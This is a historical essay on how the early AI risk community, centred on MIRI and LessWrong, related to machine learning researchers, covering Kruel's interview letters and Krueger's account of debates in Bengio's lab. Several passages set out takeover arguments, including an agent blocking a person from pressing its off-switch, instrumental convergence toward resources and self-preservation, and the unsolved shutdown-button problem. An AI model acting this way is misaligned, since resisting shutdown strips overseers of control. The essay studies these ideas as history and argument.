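# The early AI risk community's distance from machine learning and what it cost in recruits

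## The early AI risk community and the idea of a recruitment cost

AI risk researchers study whether advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and how to prevent it. Much of this work now takes place in companies and university groups that use machine learning (ML), in which systems learn from data or experience. Before about 2016, most people working on the problem worked outside the field of ML. They wrote essays, philosophy and mathematics, and seldom published where ML researchers would see their work. Participants still disagree about whether that distance kept ML researchers from joining them, and how many would otherwise have joined.

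### The community and its argument

Two institutes and an internet forum formed the core of the early AI risk community. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led at Oxford, dates from 2005. In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, grew out of Yudkowsky's posts there. The community had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Two of its key funders, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, had made their money in technology companies.

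The basic argument starts with a capable system that has the wrong goal. Designers can only give a system a goal they know how to specify, and the specification may leave out things they care about. Bostrom illustrated the point in 2003 with a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that optimises for the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness and so, in the words of a MIRI meeting summary (2014), "tiles the universe with smiling faces". A weak system with such a goal is a nuisance, but a strong one could pursue it in ways that nobody foresaw and that people could not undo.

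The reason to expect such a system to resist correction is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008. Yudkowsky gave a small example in October 2013, at a meeting transcribed in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later funded much of the field. An agent's goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible. If someone switches it off, the stack will be lower, so the agent has a reason to put a hand in front of the switch. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, proposed a rule that the agent maximises its score but must always shut down when a certain light goes on. Yudkowsky objected that the agent would still block a person who reached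 for the button, to keep the light from going on, and Steinhardt agreed.

MIRI gave reasons for its mathematical approach. MIRI (2015) concluded that if nobody could write a program to pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, even with a computer the size of Jupiter, then basic concepts were missing, and that those concepts would be useful whatever design future AI systems had. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explained that the purpose was to resolve confusions about ideas such as alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend), not to supply finished designs.

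### How the community published

After ten years the Singularity Institute had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals, according to a 2011 LessWrong post, *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*. This was partly a choice. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director that year, gave reasons for it in an April 2011 post, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that articles on websites seemed to get more attention than their journal counterparts, that journal articles took time, money and expertise, and that reviewers disliked novelty. He also thought it was easier to work with established academics who had already overcome those obstacles. That December, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he acknowledged that papers in the common style would make the institute more credible and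 help other researchers understand the problems.

Papers came late in the community's process. Most of the institute's papers borrowed heavily from mailing lists and LessWrong posts, according to one participant in a forum exchange about the charge that *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* ("Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for safe and beneficial AI). The participant added that far more people read the papers on the institutes' websites than in the journals. That is probably true, but those readers may not have included many ML researchers.

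The publication record reflects this distance from machine learning. MIRI lists 84 articles for the years 2001 to 2015. None appeared at the main ML conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS), ICML and ICLR, or at UAI, a smaller conference on reasoning under uncertainty. Thirty-nine exist only as the institute's own technical reports, working papers, drafts and notes. Others went to philosophy conferences, edited books and a conference series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability. The closest to the mainstream were an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, and three workshop papers at AAAI, a large general AI conference. MIRI's first UAI papers came in 2016 and its first NeurIPS paper in 2018. The list leaves out most of the Future of Humanity Institute's work, so it is a better measure of MIRI's distance than of the whole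 community's.

The material also changed over time. Muehlhauser told the October 2013 meeting that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy research, community-building and training in rationality, and that he had turned to technical research at the beginning of 2013. In a LessWrong comment he added that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy rather than Friendly AI itself. The new technical work became known as agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and decision-making. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, covers topics such as decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements one has not yet proved or disproved). An ML researcher would mostly have found essays and forecasts in 2010 and mathematical logic in 2014, with few experiments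 to run in either year.

### Deep learning after 2012

MIRI turned to mathematics within months of a result that persuaded much of the AI field to take up deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from their network's five best guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with about 26% for the next best entry.

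Before then, only a few laboratories had focused mainly on neural networks, chiefly Hinton's in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, Yann LeCun's in New York and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Switzerland. Most ML researchers preferred methods that were easier to train and had stronger mathematical guarantees. Companies then moved quickly, and by January 2014 Google had bought Hinton's start-up and the London company DeepMind, and Facebook had hired LeCun.

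The AI risk community learned of the change unevenly. At the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "they lost, right?", and Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky knew about the newer deep networks but regarded them as a different and more transparent kind of thing. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a large patchwork of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms, but he considered that a poor starting point for safety, which he thought required a system designed for it from the ground up. The community's distance from ML therefore came partly from a judgement about what safe AI would require and partly from a lack of contact with the field.

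There were also few deep learning researchers to recruit before 2012, which limits what the community could have lost. An early recruit could still have mattered a good deal, since students from the few deep learning laboratories of that time went on to lead much of the field.

### Recruitment cost

The recruitment cost is the number of researchers, or years of their work, that the field lost because of how the early community worked and wrote. In researchers, it is the number who would have joined under some other approach minus the number who did. A count of ML researchers who stayed away does not measure it, because many of them would have stayed away regardless. Someone who joined in 2017 but would otherwise have joined in 2013 adds four years to the cost.

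Estimating the recruitment cost requires a specific alternative for comparison. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described one at the October 2013 meeting. He said MIRI could get more people either by interesting mathematicians in its work or by going after academics in Steinhardt's field, and he wanted MIRI to do more to reach those academics. The estimate should also count the gains from MIRI's approach. Muehlhauser reported that technical research got much more traction with academics than strategy research had, and attracted stronger thinkers.

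A researcher can drop out at any of three steps: hearing the argument, finding it worth attention, and having both a problem to work on and a job to do it in. If *N* is the number of ML researchers, and *h*, *a* and *w* are the shares who pass each step having passed the one before, then the number who join is

*J* = *N* × *h* × *a* × *w*

The number of recruits lost to bad presentation depends on whether persuaded researchers can find a problem to work on and a post. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 researchers, a fifth of them hear the argument, a tenth of those take it seriously, and a twentieth of those find a problem and a post. One person joins. Clearer writing that doubles the share who take the argument seriously brings in one more. If half of those persuaded could find a problem and a post, ten would join, and the same improvement in writing would bring in ten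 more.

People at the time saw potential recruits being lost at each step. Muehlhauser told Steinhardt on 21 January 2014, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, that the AI researchers he approached had usually never studied the issue. A researcher might say that AI was 300 years away, admit to having read nothing on the question, and decline to spend time on it. Steinhardt thought the safety of autonomous systems was important, but he disagreed with some of the first claims he had seen on MIRI's website. He advised showing researchers a well-identified "next core difficulty" and a way to measure progress on it, because people tend to work on what they can evaluate.

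MIRI's best attempt at such a problem was the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky told the October 2013 meeting that he did not consider this a big obstacle to AI. Its value was that it was precise enough for other people to work on, though it was a problem for logicians. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford, thought a description in plain English would be enough, since academics are trained to formalise problems themselves. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else would work on it.

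### Four explanations

If ML researchers stayed away because of the form and venue of the work, the recruitment cost was larger than under any other explanation, because the community could have changed both. Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural and communication distance was perhaps MIRI's bigger problem, and that much of Yudkowsky's writing was neither clear nor concise. A LessWrong commenter who asked about the purpose of SIAI's papers doubted this explanation. The commenter suspected that the lack of peer review was not the real reason for most researchers who cited it, and that they would not have taken the institute seriously anyway.

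The content explanation is that researchers understood the claims and rejected them. Steinhardt and Amodei found failures of the smiling-faces kind implausible, and Steinhardt did not think decision theory was likely to be relevant to AI safety. If he was typical, publishing the decision theory in a NIPS paper would have changed little.

The timing explanation is that AI was too weak for the problem to show. Steinhardt observed that academics often agree a problem is important but still wait until they have the tools to solve it. On career incentives, Steinhardt wondered whether some researchers preferred not to think that their own work could do harm, and Muehlhauser wondered whether they wrote what was best for their funding and status. The rewards of ordinary ML were also growing. In an August 2015 conversation, Steinhardt said that recent progress and the excitement about it were drawing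 top talent into the field, according to notes from Open Philanthropy (2015).

The four explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | In the same years, researchers respond better to the same claims in ML's own terms and venues | Researchers reject the restated claims just as often |
| Content | Researchers who have read the argument closely name a premise they reject | Most of those who dismiss the argument have never read it |
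| Timing | Interest rises as AI systems improve, even among people who have met no new version of the argument | Interest jumps after a paper or a meeting, while the systems stay much the same |
| Incentives | People who accept the argument stay put until grants and posts appear, then move | Funded posts stay empty, or people move at a loss to their careers |

Several of these conditions changed together, so their effects are hard to separate in practice. When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presented safety in ML's terms in 2016, deep learning was already booming and new money was arriving. A rise in recruits after that date fits all four explanations. Cases in which only one condition changed are more informative, such as a researcher who heard the old argument in the old style and accepted it anyway.

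### Testimony from people who joined

Much of what people know about this history comes from researchers who joined the field, which creates a selection effect because they differ from those who did not join. Many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with influencing their decision to enter the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. This is good evidence that the writings recruited some people, but it doesn't show how many others they put off. If five readers in a hundred joined and all five praise the essays, the other ninety-five may still have been indifferent or repelled. Steinhardt suspected something similar in 2014, when he said that Yudkowsky's style had brought many people to LessWrong but did not suit the researchers MIRI most wanted.

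The bias also makes objections to the argument itself look less important than they were. Everyone who joined came to accept at least part of the argument, so when joiners recall what held them back, they will tend to mention the tone of the forum, the weakness of AI at the time or the lack of jobs. People who read the argument and found it wrong are mostly absent from such recollections. One outsider who has spoken up is Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, who told Transformer that academics felt the suspicion one has of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Her remark could refer to the community's manner or to its doctrine.

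The remedy is to ask people regardless of whether they joined. Gates (2022) and Collin Burns did this on a small scale in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, showing introductory safety materials to randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. Such a sample includes people who find the argument wrong or dull. But the study came about a decade too late to capture researchers who encountered the argument before deep learning became dominant, and their reasons survive mainly in letters and interviews from the time.

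## Letters to AI researchers about extinction risk, 2011–2013

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member with no academic post, began emailing AI researchers to ask how likely their field was to cause human extinction. He posted most of the replies on the forum under the name XiXiDu. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series to 2011–2013. The replies are among the few records of what researchers outside the early AI risk community thought of its claims before deep learning became dominant in the field.

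### The letter

The subject line was "Questions regarding possible risks from artificial intelligence". Kruel wrote that he wanted to learn how academics saw AGI and its risks, and was curious about the recipient's opinion "as a noted expert". He said he was "conducting an informal interview for a community blog", LessWrong, and was not a journalist or an academic. He asked for permission to publish the answers, offered further reading to anyone interested, and listed the people he had already interviewed.

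In an early version, the questions covered:

- the years by which the recipient saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence
- the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", which Kruel defined as AGI that could modify itself and was not provably non-dangerous
- the probability that a human-level AGI would make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years
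- whether it was important to work out how to make AI "provably friendly to us and our values" before trying to build AGI
- how AI compared with other threats to human survival, and whether people worried about it too much or too little
- any milestone that would put human-level AI within five years

Kruel gave no reason why anyone should want a proof of friendliness, and he left out instrumental convergence. He knew Omohundro's paper on the subject and found it unconvincing, as he told a critic in the comments on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. Recipients therefore saw the community's conclusions but hardly any of its reasoning.

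Kruel had two conflicting aims. He wanted to measure academic opinion, which calls for neutral questions. He also hoped to spread concern among professors, whose students or colleagues might get involved, and that calls for an argument. A forum member proposed asking researchers to suppose that in 100 years someone could build an AI able to improve itself far beyond human ability, and then asking how important it would be to make it safe first. Kruel objected that this would lead people to the desired answer, when the point in dispute was whether the supposition was true. He was right about the survey, but the proposed question would have been a better introduction to the subject.

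He accepted other advice, replacing "human-level" with "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and later adding "or better, perhaps unevenly". He also replaced the question about provable friendliness with one about the importance of researching the risks. One reader thought that dropping "human-level" had improved the replies a lot, but the estimates of extinction risk hardly changed. Under the early wording, Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories put the risk below 1%, and Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, put it at 0.1%. After the change, Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona answered "near zero" and the computer scientist Peter Gacs "near 1%". These are four different people, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no sign that the wording was the main obstacle.

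### Who replied

Kruel interviewed 37 people, according to *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI forecasts. Twenty of them gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and the median dates were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most respondents seemed to find extinction implausible, though AI Impacts gives no tally and illustrates this with eleven arbitrarily chosen replies.

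AI Impacts sorted 27 of the interviewees by field: 10 were AGI researchers, 13 were other AI researchers, one was a futurist and three were none of these. It did not count ML researchers separately, but they seem to have been a minority. The clear cases include Michael Littman, who worked on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), the statistician Larry Wasserman, Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Leo Pape, a postdoc in Schmidhuber's group. Others worked on automated theorem proving or the symbolic processing of language, and a few, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers, were not AI researchers. So the replies are better evidence about AI researchers of the older kind than about ML researchers.

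AGI researchers were a small part of the AI field in 2011, so ten out of 27 is a high share. This is partly because Kruel, besides writing to anyone well known or widely cited, searched for terms such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal general agent, and took suggestions from LessWrong. The AGI researchers gave early dates. Pei Wang, Shane Legg, Laurent Orseau and Richard Loosemore expected an even chance of human-level AI by some year between 2020 and 2032. Littman answered 2062, Finin said 100 years away, and Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, said 2200. The overall median of 2035 falls between these two groups, so it describes neither of them well.

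When Kruel posted *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* in June 2011, he reported that most of the experts he had written to had not responded. He said he had contacted "many hundreds" of researchers. If he wrote to 400, the 37 interviews would be a response rate of about 9%.

Some people wrote back only to decline. A roboticist replied that he was not a futurist, and another researcher did not feel well enough informed to give an opinion in public. A third considered speculation about AI a waste of time until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein made a conceptual breakthrough. Those who did not reply may have had any of these reasons, or may have been busy.

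### The reasons they gave

Four of the best-known respondents disagreed with one another almost as much as with the early community:

| Respondent | Even chance of human-level AI by | Extinction through badly done AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Rejected the question as meaningless | Zero |
| Michael Littman | 2062 | "Epsilon", or vanishingly small |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | No date in his interview | "Low for the next few months" |
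| Shane Legg | 2028 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", within about a year of human-level AI |

Hayes, known for his work on encoding knowledge so that programs can reason with it, fits the content explanation best. He called the idea of extinction through AI "ludicrous." He argued that learning makes a machine better informed but no more intelligent, that nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification, and that a machine would have no ambitions unless somebody built them in. He pictured a superintelligent question-answering system as an unworldly scholar who wants only to be left alone to think.

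LessWrong readers replied that a system needs no ill will to be dangerous, because one that cared only about answering a hard question would have a reason to take over more computers. Kruel had not included that argument in his letter, so Hayes had no chance to address it. But they also assumed something Hayes denied, that such a system would care about anything. One forum member sided with Hayes, suggesting that a far better version of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, might answer questions without any tendency to change itself or the world. Politer wording would not have resolved this disagreement about how AI systems would work.

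Another member suspected that experts were unworried because they did not know the mathematical theory of ideal AI, including AIXI. When asked about this, Hayes replied that he knew the theory but did not consider it directly relevant to AI practice. He added that AGI as a field probably existed only because most experts found the "more hysterical" predictions about AI implausible.

Littman had worked in AI for almost 25 years. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he argued that intelligence grows by trying things out in the world, so a machine could not improve rapidly just by examining itself. He gave it a 1% chance of becoming superhuman within five years, since five years would leave time for some experiments. He also thought that a proof of friendliness was impossible, because even humans are not provably friendly to one another.

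Littman also complained about presentation. He wrote that after every robot demonstration someone asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, and that the question stopped all useful discussion. The early community was not responsible for the films, but anyone who wrote to him about extinction had to overcome the association. He was still willing to talk, and he joined the forum discussion to explain that his date of 2050 for a 10% chance was partly a joke. He had taken it from a trend line for algorithms that solve a standard logic problem. His dates are probably among the twenty complete sets, in which case the medians include this estimate.

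Unlike Hayes and Littman, Schmidhuber thought that within a few decades a machine could well raise itself to superhuman intelligence in hours or days, mostly because some of his own group's work seemed "almost there". One example was the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change serves its goal. But he considered attempts to ensure that all AI would be friendly "doomed". Once the method was public, many users would give such machines many different goals, and competition would decide which goals survived. He already believed in much of the danger, so a clearer statement of it would have done little to recruit him without a reason to think it could be prevented.

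Legg's answers fit the timing explanation. According to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he had completed a PhD on machine superintelligence in 2008, won a prize from the Singularity Institute, and co-founded DeepMind a year before the interview. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, but he doubted that much of the work could be done yet. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its safety to be "very shaky". He thought the main obstacle was cultural rather than financial, and that the subject would stay on the fringe until progress in AI led people to expect human-level systems within their lifetimes.

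Legg knew the argument in its early form and accepted it anyway, and he later worked on safety at DeepMind, so the community's style did not put off everyone with the right skills. Others were less concerned than Legg and gave reasons related to timing. Schmidhuber reported that most AI researchers did not think the risks were relevant "right now", and an anonymous respondent took the risks seriously but saw no threat from the AI that existed then.

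The researchers hardly mentioned career incentives. One declined to be interviewed because the company that had bought his company did not allow such interviews, and Legg mentioned money only because Kruel asked about it. Kruel did not ask about jobs, grants or reputation, so the researchers' silence is weak evidence of how much these mattered.

### The quarrel over the letter

Some forum members worried that the letters were doing harm. One wrote that Kruel did not understand the Singularity Institute's claims and approached researchers "in a style that looks crankish". This member approved of asking outsiders, and had heard that the institute was quietly talking to some influential groups itself. But the member thought few things would prejudice researchers more than an unstructured list of absurd-sounding claims.

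Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, appears to have written the most popular comment on *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. The commenter made the same point more gently, warning that a short, unsolicited email could convey little and had little credibility, yet might be a researcher's first or most memorable encounter with the subject. Researchers who got a bad impression might then dismiss more careful work, such as a book Bostrom was preparing, which came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

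Kruel replied that he had never claimed to represent the institute, that he had asked it for advice, and that Muehlhauser had listed the interviews among useful tasks for volunteers. He saw no way to ask many researchers about this topic "without sounding a bit wacky". He argued that telling them to read Yudkowsky's essays would not work either, because they had no reason to think Yudkowsky knew something they did not. The dispute reached the community's wiki, where an editor briefly changed the description of the series to "unreflective, poorly thought-out", according to the edit history of XiXiDu's *Interview Series On Risks From AI*. On the discussion page preserved in *Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel answered that he had twice asked the forum to refine the questions and had changed them both times. Another defender admitted that some questions were "cringe-inducing" but found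 some of the answers insightful.

The comments under the interviews may have done as much damage as the letter. Forum members called Hayes "clueless" and dismissed the respondents as experts in narrow AI whose opinions on general AI deserved little weight. Another member, tired of this lack of charity, pointed out that the interviewees almost certainly knew more than their critics about technical questions. Since Kruel's letter named LessWrong, any researcher who looked up the forum could read how its members treated people who replied.

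The critics were right that the letter was a poor advertisement, but nobody could show that it had turned anyone away. The replies show that an unknown volunteer could get considered answers from at least a minority of the established researchers he approached. They are much weaker evidence of how the same people would have responded to a reasoned case from a colleague. William Uther, one of the computer scientists who replied, came close to the community's view on his own. He expected AI problems to resemble the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom does what it was told and floods the house, more than the Terminator. He found such problems less worrying because the AI would not be trying to hurt anyone. A better letter would have explained why a system like that might resist being switched off, and Uther could then have accepted or rebutted the point.

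Kruel reported one possible recruit, a professor who told him that the subject was important and that he would now research it. Kruel did not name the professor, so readers cannot check whether he did the research.

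## A deep learning laboratory in Montreal hears the arguments

Kruel wrote to researchers as a stranger, but in 2013 David Krueger began making a similar case from inside one of the few deep learning laboratories. He had joined Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal as a master's student, largely because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. In 2026 he published an account of how his colleagues reacted. Much of it relies on his memory alone, more than ten years after the events, and he has campaigned ever since for the view his colleagues had rejected. Readers can check some of it against his own earlier writing and interviews with Bengio.

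### Krueger's arrival

Krueger entered Reed College in 2007. There he met an admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who convinced him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. He did not expect to live to see it. When he came across machine learning, he thought it looked like "glorified statistics", and a professor told him in 2009 that neural networks did not work. In late 2012 he took Hinton's online course on neural networks. His estimate of the time to human-level AI fell from about a century to a couple of decades, and he decided to join a deep learning group.

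He already knew the extinction argument from what he calls obscure corners of the internet. He thought it was pretty good but was never quite convinced that a superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) would necessarily want to take over. He worried more that competition would push people into building such systems recklessly. He acted on the early community's ideas only when he saw that deep learning worked. As far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely because of extinction risk, after Owain Evans, who had started a couple of years earlier. If that is even roughly right, the early community had sent almost nobody into the deep learning laboratories by 2013.

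Krueger expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. Most had not thought about it, and a few looked forward to it. Krueger had already told much the same story in *Facing ai extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, where he called the main reasons for the neglect "cultural and historical". He argued that after several rounds of hype and disappointment, most AI researchers had by 2012 stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and worked on narrow tasks such as autonomous driving.

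Bengio's recollection agrees with this. In an autumn 2023 interview, published in Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he said he had first come across the idea about a decade earlier and that in the ML community "it was not a subject". He named Krueger as a student who had been very concerned, but said he himself "didn't really pay too much attention". By 2013 the early community had been writing for more than ten years, yet the head of a leading deep learning group had apparently not heard its argument.

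### The email thread

Krueger kept his views to himself at first. In the earliest exchange he remembers, a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once AI became superhuman. He answered that it would "eat the earth", which, like Kruel's letter, put the conclusion before the reasoning. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a system would probably want to expand as far as it could and would find other uses for the planet's matter. The others still seemed to think he was crazy, and were surprised that he had a view at all.

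Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and found a large audience for a dry work of philosophy. Newspapers and broadcasters repeated simplified versions of its argument. Krueger recalls that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation, and that many dismissed the book as "philosophy". He still credits it with starting the discussion, because researchers who would have preferred to ignore the subject now felt they had to defend themselves in public. The book probably made many more researchers aware of the argument, but some of them less willing to take it seriously.

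The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, tried a milder approach. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, along with a document of research priorities. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all signed the letter, as did the founders of DeepMind. Krueger thought the document lacked urgency and suspected that this was deliberate, to win wider support. If so, it worked, since people who had no patience with talk of extinction signed the letter. But signing required little of them, and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio did not change the direction of their research.

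Around then Bengio went on Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, to play down the fears that Bostrom's book had aroused. He sent the programme to his group's mailing list, with an article that Krueger describes as critical of the open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with "the alarmists", though not entirely. He quoted a passage from the research priorities on why instrumental convergence would lead a system to resist being switched off. He also pointed out that nobody had yet designed a workable shutdown button for an intelligent agent, a problem MIRI had set out in a paper. He acknowledged, however, that nobody had proved that AI would seek power by default. He recommended Kruel's interviews for the opinions of other researchers.

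Someone who was learning to train neural networks alongside the laboratory's members thus gave them the reasoning that Kruel had left out. Krueger wrote 21 of the thread's 66 replies and Bengio wrote 11. Other people wrote the remaining 34, so the group took an interest.

Krueger has published his own opening email but none of Bengio's, so Bengio's side of the argument is known only from Krueger's memory. He recalls Bengio saying that people were worried because they "read too much science fiction", and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. Bostrom's argument does not depend on brain size, so the point about whales, though sound, does not answer it. Krueger thought the objections were poor. He is not a neutral judge, but if he remembers them correctly, they sound like quick answers from people who had not studied the question.

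### What the leading researchers said in public

The press mostly presented the subject as a dispute between famous outsiders and real experts. Stephen Hawking had warned about loss of control in an April 2014 article with Tegmark and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Elon Musk spoke that October of "summoning the demon", and Bill Gates voiced concern in January 2015. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) mocked these warnings as a panic and presented the views of people who worked on machine learning. LeCun stressed the difference between intelligence and autonomy, and called Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". LeCun also said around this time that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising deserved thought and precautions, as genetic engineering had in the 1970s, but that there was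 plenty of time.

Others were more dismissive. Andrew Ng, who had founded Google Brain and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted him saying that most people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". In the same collection, Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that people were confusing intelligence with free will. Littman, one of Kruel's interviewees, called it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up suddenly and turn on people.

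These objections don't address the argument that Omohundro and Bostrom had made, which doesn't require a system to be conscious or to have any will beyond the goal its designers give it. The misunderstanding resulted partly from the early community's distance from machine learning, since it had published so little where Ng or Etzioni would have come across the argument in its original form. By 2015, though, Bostrom's book was available to anyone who wanted to read his version.

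Bengio addressed the argument more directly in a published interview, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016). Asked whether AI could start improving itself and escape control, he replied that this was "not how AI is built these days". He said machine learning systems acquired information slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only in very specialised ways. He thought people grossly overestimated the field's progress, and joked that it should be called artificial stupidity. He also linked the public's fear to science fiction, which lends some support to Krueger's memory of the earlier remark. When Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the consequences, Bengio said "Absolutely", but he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

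Krueger remembers Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all playing down the risk, but Hinton was gloomier than that suggests. In an exchange with Bostrom that The New Yorker reported in November 2015, Hinton said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, then, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

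Despite their differences, the four men agreed that the danger was far off. This fits the timing explanation, and it was reasonable given the systems they were building. But it does not fully answer the early community's view that the problem might take decades to solve.

### From mockery to polite disinterest

Krueger remembers open mockery giving way to respect by about 2016. The paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a first workshop on AI safety at a leading ML conference had given the subject some legitimacy. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would answer "That's cool" and describe their own work on computer vision or some other topic. If he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He felt they were treating him like a cult member, politely changing the subject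 to avoid hearing more. Some also thought talk of extinction distracted from more immediate problems.

A LessWrong discussion provides a check on his memory. V_V (2016), in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, posted extracts from the Knight interview and grouped Bengio with Ng and LeCun as sceptics. One commenter replied that LeCun and Bengio approved of people thinking about long-term safety, whereas Ng considered predictions beyond five years useless. The user jsteinhardt, presumably Jacob Steinhardt, added that it was unproductive to assign such people to sides.

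Krueger, by then a PhD student, wrote in the same discussion that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all "moved" and that the ML community's attitude had improved tremendously. He expected the improvement to continue but doubted it would be fast enough. In his less generous 2026 account, the mainstream view lay somewhere between Ng telling him he was wasting his time and Bengio telling him he probably was. He describes the same direction of change in both accounts, but ten more years of argument may have led him to remember it as less encouraging than it felt at the time.

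Bengio took part in the discussion. He attended the Future of Life Institute's January 2017 conference on beneficial AI and told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that he had particularly enjoyed the economists' talks on the effects of automation. He continued to work on giving neural networks the ability to reason.

Krueger met researchers who accepted that safety was a legitimate topic but felt no need to work on it themselves. If ridicule had been the main obstacle, its decline should have brought many researchers into the field. His account suggests that respectability was not enough, but it rests on a handful of conversations he reconstructs from memory.

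### Stuart Russell and the style explanation

Russell's case is harder to reconcile with the view that style kept researchers away. He had the academic standing that Yudkowsky lacked, having co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. He raised the risk on a panel at IJCAI, a major AI conference, in 2013, the year before Bostrom's book appeared. He argued that control would become a central part of AI research, just as containment is central to nuclear fusion research.

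Krueger thought Russell's support should have been a turning point, but he said people in his own part of the field wrote Russell off as a "GOFAI" researcher. The term is short for "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning took over in the 1990s. Russell was not an amateur, and he made the same case without the strange vocabulary. If those had been deep learning researchers' main objections, they should have listened to him.

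One reply is that Russell was an outsider too. Deep learning researchers had been the underdogs of AI until 2012, and had just watched their methods beat the alternatives. To them, a textbook author from an older school was not an obvious authority on what neural networks would become. He also made his case in articles and on panels, without experiments on the systems they were training. His reception therefore shows that academic standing was not enough, but it does not show how they would have responded to a senior deep learning researcher with experimental results on neural networks. No leading deep learning academic was making the case in those years, and Krueger, who worked in deep learning, was a student without such results.

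The reply weakens the evidence but does not make it support the style explanation. Calling someone old-fashioned is a judgement about the speaker, and a community that wanted to avoid the subject could have found fault with almost anyone.

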